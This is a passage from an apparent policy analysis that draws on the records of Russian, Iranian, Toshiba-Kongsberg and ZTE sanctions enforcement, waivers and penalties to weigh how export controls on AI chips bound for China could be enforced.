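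The EU's transit ban covered dual-use goods first, so its effect can be estimated by comparing them with other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues found that fewer dual-use goods disappeared on the way to Central Asia and the Caucasus in 2023 than trends in other goods implied. Industrial and luxury goods showed no similar improvement. This difference suggests that the ban had some effect, although it did not end the disappearances, and the growing threat of American sanctions may also have contributed. Exporters could still declare a false route or product, but the researchers found little sign that mislabelling played an important part overall.

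The EU has been more reluctant than the United States to sanction companies in third countries, and by September 2024 it had sanctioned far fewer of them, according to Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński. Its rules can also weaken before they take effect, because member states have to agree on them. A ban on helping to ship Russian liquefied gas to other countries was due to begin in January 2027, but in July 2026 the EU agreed to a one-year exemption that will renew automatically. Greece, whose companies operate many of the tankers, had requested the exemption (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, *Sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

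The transit ban cost European exporters very little. Brookings calls the suspicious exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus "a rounding error" for Germany and Italy. Nvidia and the server makers have more reason to resist a similar ban on AI chips, because Southeast Asia is a far more important market for them than Central Asia and the Caucasus are for European exporters.

### How far the Russian evidence applies to AI chips

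Russia's military suppliers buy huge numbers of small parts from many companies. A January 2024 study by the KSE Institute and a group of sanctions experts found that Russia had imported more than $22 billion of components critical to its military industry in ten months of 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) reports that the study also examined almost 2,800 foreign components from captured or destroyed weapons, and that nearly all came from producers based in the countries that had imposed the controls, mostly through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

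AI servers should be much easier to track than parts for Russian weapons. If smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, they would fill 35,000 eight-chip servers. Each server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, has serial numbers and needs a data centre with ample power. Nvidia designs most of the chips, so one company's records cover much of the trade. Consistent enforcement could therefore stop a larger share of AI chips than of weapon parts. But one successful chip order can bring in millions of dollars, which pays for more elaborate deception than an order of capacitors would.

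Russia could also turn to Chinese products. Producers outside the sanctioning countries supplied about 67 per cent of its priority goods by June 2026, up from 55 per cent in 2023, according to a presentation hosted by the Stockholm School of Economics (*Russian Sanctions Circumvention*, 2026). Chinese AI companies have fewer good substitutes for Nvidia's latest chips, so the controls do more damage when they work, but they also leave buyers desperate enough to pay smugglers several times the American price.

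Threatening banks with secondary sanctions might work quite well in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where large banks depend on access to dollars. Deciding which payments to stop would be harder. A Malaysian company that pays Supermicro for servers looks the same to its bank whether it plans to install them or send them to Shenzhen. Money from China could be payment for smuggled servers or rent for computing power. Banks that faced punishment for honest mistakes would probably refuse much of this business, as Chinese banks did with Russia, and the three countries' governments would resent it.

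Threatening Chinese banks over chip sales would be much less credible. Russia accounts for only about 4 per cent of China's trade, so a large Chinese bank could drop its Russian customers to protect its American business. But the buyers in the chip trade are Chinese companies, and the Chinese government wants them to have the computing power. Cutting off a major Chinese bank would also stop many American companies from paying their suppliers. Former Treasury official Edward Fishman asked in Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia* whether Washington really wants to strain its relationship with the UAE or China. Beijing's 2025 rare earth restrictions were enough to make Washington suspend the Affiliates Rule, and sanctions on a large bank would invite a stronger response.

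Ribakova is more optimistic. She told the commission that the Russian case had left the power of financial sanctions "very much intact", and recommended using technology controls on Russia as a pilot for a future confrontation with China. CSIS warns that frequent threats of such sanctions give other countries a reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar. China's payment system already handles more than $100 billion a day. Both views may be right, because threatening sanctions can work now and still make later threats less effective.

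The sanctions on Russia also had the support of nearly all advanced economies, whereas Singapore openly declines to enforce America's chip controls. Washington never offered to license the banned components to Russia for a 25 per cent fee, as it did with H200s for China. The Russian case is therefore better evidence of how a new threat of sanctions can affect evasion than of how selling exceptions does.

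## Evidence from waived and reversed penalties: Iran, Toshiba and ZTE

Most changes to the Russia sanctions made them stricter. American policy towards Iran has alternated between tightening and easing for 30 years, so it offers more examples of officials threatening foreign companies with a penalty and then waiving it. This section also covers Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer that was penalised years late, and ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company whose penalty the American government reversed.

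### The 1998 waiver for Total, Gazprom and Petronas

President Clinton signed the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act in August 1996 to deny Iran money for terrorism and weapons programmes. The Congressional Research Service's survey *Iran Sanctions* calls it the first major US sanction on Iran to authorise penalties against companies in third countries. The law required the President to impose two penalties from a list of six on any company that invested more than $40 million a year in Iran's oil and gas fields. A year later, the threshold fell to $20 million because US allies had not joined the effort. The penalties included a ban on US government contracts and a $10 million annual limit on loans from American banks. The law set no deadline for investigations, and it let the President waive the penalties in the national interest.

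In September 1997 Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia agreed to develop part of South Pars, one of the world's largest gas fields. They would invest $2 billion and later recover it, along with about $600 million in finance charges and a fee of $1.4 billion. The law did not take away the fee, so even a penalty they were sure to face would have deterred them only if it cost them more than $1.4 billion.

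The State Department's *Report to the Congress, Iran and Libya Sanctions Act* concluded that the penalties would have had little effect on Total, Gazprom and Petronas. Total had sold many of its American assets before signing the deal, Gazprom had cancelled a $750 million credit line from the US Export-Import Bank, and Petronas had few connections to the United States.

On 18 May 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright ruled that the law covered the investment, but waived the penalties. The companies gave up nothing in return, though their governments made promises on other matters. According to a White House fact sheet reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Waiver of Sanctions Under Iran and Libya Sanctions Act* (1998), the EU undertook to do more to keep sensitive technology from Iranian weapons programmes, and Russia had recently issued orders that strengthened its export controls.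 The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Background Officials* (1998) describes the waiver as part of a wider bargain with the EU that also covered a dispute over US sanctions on Cuba and a new trade initiative.

Allied resistance therefore explains the waiver at least as well as any lack of resolve. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Waives Sanctions on Iran Gas Deal* quotes the British prime minister, Tony Blair, as saying, "We've avoided a showdown over sanctions with which we don't agree."

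In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State Iran and Libya Sanctions Act (ILSA)*, Albright said she expected "like decisions" for EU companies in similar future cases as long as the EU kept cooperating. At the House International Relations Committee's hearing *The Impact of Sanctions on U.S. Policy Interests*, one speaker complained that the administration was "essentially granting a blanket waiver". The speaker added that within a week EU leaders had interpreted the deal as covering pipelines too, contrary to the joint statement of 18 May.

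### Investment in Iran after the waiver

The Congressional Research Service lists ten foreign investments in Iranian energy between February 1999 and October 2002, worth about $7.8 billion. EU companies took part in six of them, worth $5.2 billion. Companies from Norway, South Korea, Canada, China and Russia made the other four. Albright had promised these companies nothing, but the United States did not punish them or the EU companies at the time.

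One of these deals reversed a small American success. In 1998 the State Department claimed some credit when the Indonesian company Bakrie apparently pulled out of Iran's Balal oilfield, though the Asian financial crisis also played a part. In April 1999 Total and Italy's Eni joined Bakrie's former Canadian partner to develop the field for $300 million.

Some people in the industry treated the waiver as a precedent. Hart Energy's *Sanctions Against Royal Dutch/Shell's Iran Project Unlikely* quotes analyst Julia Nanay, who expected Washington to waive the penalties for Shell's $800 million project or take no action. She called it "the beginning of the end of sanctions".

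It is harder to show that the waiver caused the investment. Iran had opened its fields to foreign companies only in late 1995, and oil prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2000. Total and its partners had signed their contract eight months before the waiver, so the threat of sanctions was already too weak to stop them. The waiver probably made more difference to companies such as Shell, which had a large American business to lose.

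### Companies that left in 2010

The United States first imposed penalties under the law on 30 September 2010, 14 years after Clinton signed it (Steptoe, *First Imposition of Sanctions by United States Under Iran Sanctions Act*, 2010). The target was Naftiran Intertrade, a Swiss-based subsidiary of Iran's national oil company. When reporters asked what the penalties would stop, a State Department lawyer conceded that other rules already prohibited most of the activity, but said the decision would warn other companies against working with Naftiran.

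More importantly, Steinberg (2010) announced that day, in *Briefing on Iran Sanction's Act Implementation*, that Total, Eni, Shell and Statoil of Norway had promised to end their Iranian investments. A "special rule" that Congress had added in July let the government spare a company that verifiably left Iran and promised not to return. Some exits were slow because Iran repaid investors gradually and leaving at once would have been very costly. Eni, for example, did not leave one oilfield until 2013.

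New foreign investment then almost stopped. The Congressional Research Service lists two Russian deals in 2011, one preliminary and one that Iran later cancelled, and no others until mid-2016, after a nuclear agreement had lifted many of the sanctions.

The special rule was not the only reason for this. The UN had tightened its sanctions on Iran in 2010, and the EU later banned almost all dealings with the country's energy sector. Even earlier, in March 2010, the traders Vitol, Glencore and Trafigura committed to stop supplying Iran with refined fuel, according to Iran Watch's *Companies Reducing Energy-Related Business with Iran*. Other companies took over some of the business that departing companies gave up. Japan's Inpex sold its stake in the Azadegan oilfield in 2010, and the Chinese state company CNPC became the operator of the northern part.

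Critics wanted the government to act faster against the companies that stayed in Iran. They warned that Western companies that had given up substantial revenue would otherwise demand an end to the sanctions, and the effort would collapse (Los Angeles Times, 2010). A distributor that turns away suspicious chip orders could make the same complaint when its rivals accept them.

Total went back to South Pars in July 2017, while the nuclear agreement was in force. It left again in 2018 after the United States withdrew from the agreement and reimposed sanctions. Total had defied an American threat over the same gas field in 1997, but by 2018 the possible penalties included a ban on any payments through American banks, a penalty the 1996 law did not include.

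### Bank fines and over-compliance

By then, the US government had also shown that it would punish foreign banks severely. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to plead guilty and pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Most of the transactions concerned Sudan.

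The banks had sent dollars through New York, so prosecutors could charge them with breaking American law on American soil. Total had not done this in 1997, and the case against it depended on a secondary sanction, which the French government regarded as illegitimate. The bank fines show that Washington could punish companies under its jurisdiction, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened if it had punished Total.

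Severe penalties can also discourage lawful trade. The 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* cites numerous accounts that sanctions had made it harder for Iran to finance medical equipment during the pandemic, even though humanitarian trade was exempt. In March 2020 the U.S. government revised its guidance to encourage foreign companies to make such sales.

Over-compliance is only part of the explanation. In September 2019 the United States designated Iran's central bank under a counterterrorism order, which removed the humanitarian exemption for dealings with it. The Treasury allowed humanitarian dealings with the bank again in February 2020. A bank that refused a payment from Iran's central bank for ventilators in December 2019 may have been obeying the law.

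The effect of the BNP Paribas fine is also hard to isolate, because the United States had been threatening since 2010 to close foreign banks' American accounts over Iran. The fines did not deter every bank. Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Treasury proposed to cut off the United Arab Emirates branches of Egypt's Banque Misr from American banks. In September the Treasury froze the US assets of Golden Global, a Turkish bank.

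### What oil buyers did when their waivers ended

A US law of December 2011 set penalties for foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, but waived them for the banks of any country that had "significantly reduced" its oil purchases from Iran. To keep the waiver, the country had to make further cuts every 180 days. The law did not define a significant reduction, but a group of senators suggested 18 per cent.

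Between 2011 and 2014–16, average purchases of Iranian oil fell by 40 to 43 per cent in India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and by 25 per cent in China. The similar cuts in four different economies suggest that they were responding to American pressure more than to their own energy needs. In January 2016 the nuclear agreement suspended the requirement to keep cutting. Customers quickly returned, and by May 2018 Iran was selling 2.45 million barrels a day, almost as much as in 2011.

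The United States left the agreement that month and restored the oil sanctions in November 2018. It exempted eight buyers for 180 days as long as they continued to reduce their purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service. In April 2019 the United States announced that it would not renew any of the exemptions after 2 May.

| Buyer (thousand barrels a day) | May 2018 | October 2018 | December 2021 |
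|---|---|---|---|
| China | 700 | 838 | 600 |
| India | 620 | 354 | 0 |
| European Union | more than 520 | 100 | 0 |
| Turkey | 200 | 161 | Unknown |
| Japan | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Others and unidentified | 133 | 150 | 496 |
| Total (rounded) | 2,450 | 1,600 | 1,100 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in Iran's oil exports came before the sanctions returned. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had stopped buying Iranian oil before they received their exemptions, presumably because they expected Washington to carry out its threat. India stopped in 2019, when the exemptions ended, but China kept buying.

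The figures for December 2021 are much less reliable. Iranian tankers were switching off their locators and transferring oil at sea, so some of the unidentified oil may have gone to China. By then the pandemic had disrupted oil demand, and a new US administration was negotiating a return to the nuclear agreement. Iranian oil was also easier to replace than Nvidia's best chips, since the 2011 law applied only when the world had enough oil from other sources.

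The US Treasury twice waived sanctions on Iranian oil in 2026 without requiring anything of the buyers. In March, during the war with Iran, it allowed the sale of Iranian oil already at sea, then let the waiver lapse in April, according to Business Today's *US to end Russian and Iranian oil waiver* (2026). On 22 June it issued a broader licence, due to last until 21 August. National Law Review's *OFAC’s General License X and the Easing of Iran Energy Sanctions* (2026) warned companies that the Treasury might revoke this licence early. The Treasury revoked it by early July and announced a new sanctions campaign in August, according to National Law Review's *United States Reverses Course on Iran* (2026).

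Cautious buyers mostly stayed away from Iranian oil. In *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low*, Gnana (2026) reported that China was still the only major customer in June and that the licence's early expiry date put others off. Accounts differ on whether India used the March waiver. Gnana reported that it had not, while the Atlantic Council's *With US sanctions temporarily lifted, is Iranian crude back on the menu?* (2026) says that India imported more than 4 million barrels in April.

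Export volumes can't be used to judge how much the 2026 waivers mattered, because a US naval blockade began in mid-April. Exports fell from about 1.8 million barrels a day between February and April to a projected 720,000 in June, despite the new licence. As of November, Iran had loaded no oil onto tankers since the August campaign began, according to a Treasury statement in Tulsa Today's *Iranian Regime Insiders Sanctioned* (2026). The blockade could have stopped the loading even if nobody feared sanctions.

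### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the CoCom controls

During the Cold War, 16 allies including the United States coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. The members agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, but each government enforced the controls on its own companies.

In 1981 a Soviet importer used KGB agents and trading companies to approach Toshiba Machine, which agreed to sell it four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, the machines were two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied their computerised controls. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, which the CoCom rules allowed. The machines helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter and harder to detect.

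The details became public only in 1987. A Norwegian inquiry then found that Kongsberg had also sold equipment through third countries. Most of the units went to other European countries, where buyers attached them to milling machines and re-exported them to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

Members of Congress proposed mandatory sanctions on both companies. The White House (1987) objected that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had to fix. The administration argued in a paper, now in the CIA's archive, that flexibility would produce more lasting progress on export controls than automatic penalties. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in its 1988 trade act, seven years after the sale. For three years, the act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred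 their parent companies from most US government contracts.

Japan and Norway began to act before those penalties took effect. Japanese prosecutors charged two Toshiba Machine executives, and in September 1987 the White House noted that Norway was about to introduce a comprehensive export control law. A year after the scandal broke, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that Japan had significantly tightened its enforcement and that companies there feared breaking the law.

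The threat of sanctions probably helped, but both governments had other reasons to act. Bown (2023) places the scandal in a period of "Japan bashing", when Americans were angry about their trade deficit and Japan's success in high technology. Japan may have feared losing far more American sales than Toshiba Machine's. As American allies, Japan and Norway also had to worry about quieter Soviet submarines, whereas Malaysia and Singapore have no such interest in keeping chips from China. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which left little time to see whether the stricter enforcement would last.

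### ZTE's reprieve

In March 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had conspired for years to get around the US embargo on Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) puts the agreed penalty at a record $1.19 billion. ZTE paid $892 million of this, and BIS suspended the settlement's seven-year denial order.

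On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the order because ZTE had lied to it, according to King & Spalding's *ZTE Reaches New Settlement with US*. The order cut ZTE off from even ordinary American components and software. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), by the law firm Wiley, says the order threatened to put the company out of business.

BIS agreed to a new settlement in June, after President Trump had discussed ZTE with Xi Jinping ahead of trade talks (WorldECR, *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE*). ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow as security and replaced its management. It also had to employ compliance coordinators for ten years, chosen by BIS and answerable to it (CM Trade Law, *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order*, 2018). BIS lifted the ban in July and imposed a new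 denial order, which it suspended. The Commerce Department (2018) called these the harshest penalties and strictest compliance measures it had ever imposed in such a case.

Diplomacy explains the timing of the reprieve better than any improvement at ZTE. But a company studying the case would still conclude that violations were expensive. Suppose a denial order would cost a large company $20 billion, and the company thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of exchanging the order for a $1.4 billion settlement. Its expected loss once BIS issues the order is 0.2 × $20 billion plus 0.8 × $1.4 billion, or about $5.1 billion, which is almost three-quarters less than it would be with no prospect of a reprieve. That reduction would not apply to a small broker in Johor, which has no reason to expect a president to negotiate on its behalf.

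Little public information exists about how well ZTE has complied since. In March 2022 a US judge found that the company had violated its probation in connection with an alleged visa fraud, but he let the probation end without a further penalty, and the case did not concern exports. ZTE's near-collapse did not deter Applied Materials, which made its illegal shipments to China after 2018, though other companies may have become more careful.

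### Waivers with and without conditions

The government received very different things in return for giving up these penalties.

| Penalty given up | What the company or buyer had to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Pars investors, 1998 | Nothing; governments promised cooperation | The project went ahead and other companies invested |
| Four European oil companies, 2010 | Leave Iran verifiably and stay out | They wound down their projects, some over several years |
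| Oil buyers, 2012 and 2018 | Keep cutting purchases | Purchases fell, but recovered after 2016 when the condition lapsed |
| ZTE, 2018 | Pay, replace managers and accept supervision | It stayed in business under supervision |
| Oil buyers, June 2026 | Nothing | The Treasury revoked the licence within weeks |

The waivers with conditions have the better record, but this comparison overstates their effect. Companies that already wanted to leave Iran had the most reason to accept the special rule, so some of the four would probably have left without it. The four also kept what they had earned in Iran, so a company that expects such an offer may decide to break the rules now and leave if the government objects.

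The most useful condition to impose on chip distributors might be that they provide evidence against others. In the earlier example, the authorities detected 25 of every 100 diversions but pursued only 15, which made diversion profitable. If each of the ten brokers they let go had provided evidence against two others whom investigators had missed, the authorities could have punished 35. They would have needed enough investigators to handle the extra cases.

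Promises from governments are harder to check. In 1998 the United States gained EU and Russian commitments on weapons technology, which may have been worth more than penalties that would not have stopped the gas project. But the commitments gave Total no reason to change its plans. Similarly, if the United States waived penalties on a Malaysian data centre in return for Malaysia's promise of stricter customs checks, that promise would give the data centre no reason to change its conduct.

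### A few large penalties or many small ones

The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), has shifted from imposing small penalties on many companies to imposing large ones on a few. *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (Early and Preble 2020) examines this change. According to CNAS (2019), OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003, with an average penalty of $22,858, and seven in 2018, with an average of $8,231,676. Total penalties therefore rose from about $3.5 million to $57.6 million.

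Early and Preble argue that "whale-hunting" has done more for compliance than "fishing" did. *Enforcing Economic Sanctions by Tarnishing Corporate Reputations* summarises their explanation, which relies on two mental shortcuts. Availability bias leads people to think an event is likely if they can easily recall an example, and a huge fine is easy to recall. Probability neglect leads them to focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how rarely it happens. If managers think this way, the severity of penalties can matter more than research on street crime suggests.

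Rational calculation could produce the same result. Assuming 1,000 companies broke the rules each year, the expected penalty for each rose from about $3,500 in 2003 to $57,600 in 2018, giving them more reason to comply. But for a broker with only $100,000 to lose, the expected penalty fell from $3,500 to $700. Imposing fewer but larger penalties may therefore deter banks and manufacturers while giving shell companies less reason to comply than before.

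Olson (2026) describes a newer paper by Preble and Early, which finds that OFAC concentrates on high-profile companies. Olson reports the argument that this deters more per case than pursuing many small violators. This is plausible because a famous company has a reputation to lose and its punishment makes the news. However, nobody can count the violations OFAC never finds, so a fall in cases might mean better compliance or less searching. Congress also raised the maximum fines in 2007, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of OFAC's strategy.

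### What share prices suggest about arms embargoes

Investors may know about illegal trade that officials have missed. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, used share prices to look for companies breaking arms embargoes. The working paper covers eight countries under UN embargoes between 1990 and 2005, and 18 events that suddenly intensified or eased their conflicts.

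If a weapons company is obeying an embargo, worse fighting should lower its share price or leave it unchanged, because it delays peace and the return of legal sales. But if the company is selling illegally, its shares may rise, because worse fighting brings more orders. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found that share prices rose when fighting worsened for companies based in countries with high corruption and little transparency in the arms trade.

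The result held in 13 of the 18 events in DellaVigna and La Ferrara's 2009 version. If each event were a coin toss, at least 13 would come out that way only about 5 per cent of the time. That is reasonable evidence, but share prices reflect investors' beliefs and are not direct evidence of shipments. Investors might also have expected legal orders from neighbouring countries that felt threatened by the fighting.

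If the investors were right, companies broke embargoes more often where their own governments were less likely to expose or punish them. This fits the earlier prediction that illegal trade will go through places where punishment is least likely, though corrupt countries may also differ in other ways, such as their ties to the governments at war.

Later research suggests that an embargo's effect also depends on who imposes it. *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2021) found that EU embargoes reduced this trade by 37 per cent, while UN embargoes had no effect. It found no sign that neighbouring countries imported more weapons to pass on, though official trade figures could easily miss such shipments. *Arms Imports in the Wake of Embargoes* (Bove and Bohmelt, 2021) notes that in 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda, which both border the Democratic Republic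 of Congo, of routinely violating its embargo on that country, though both denied it.
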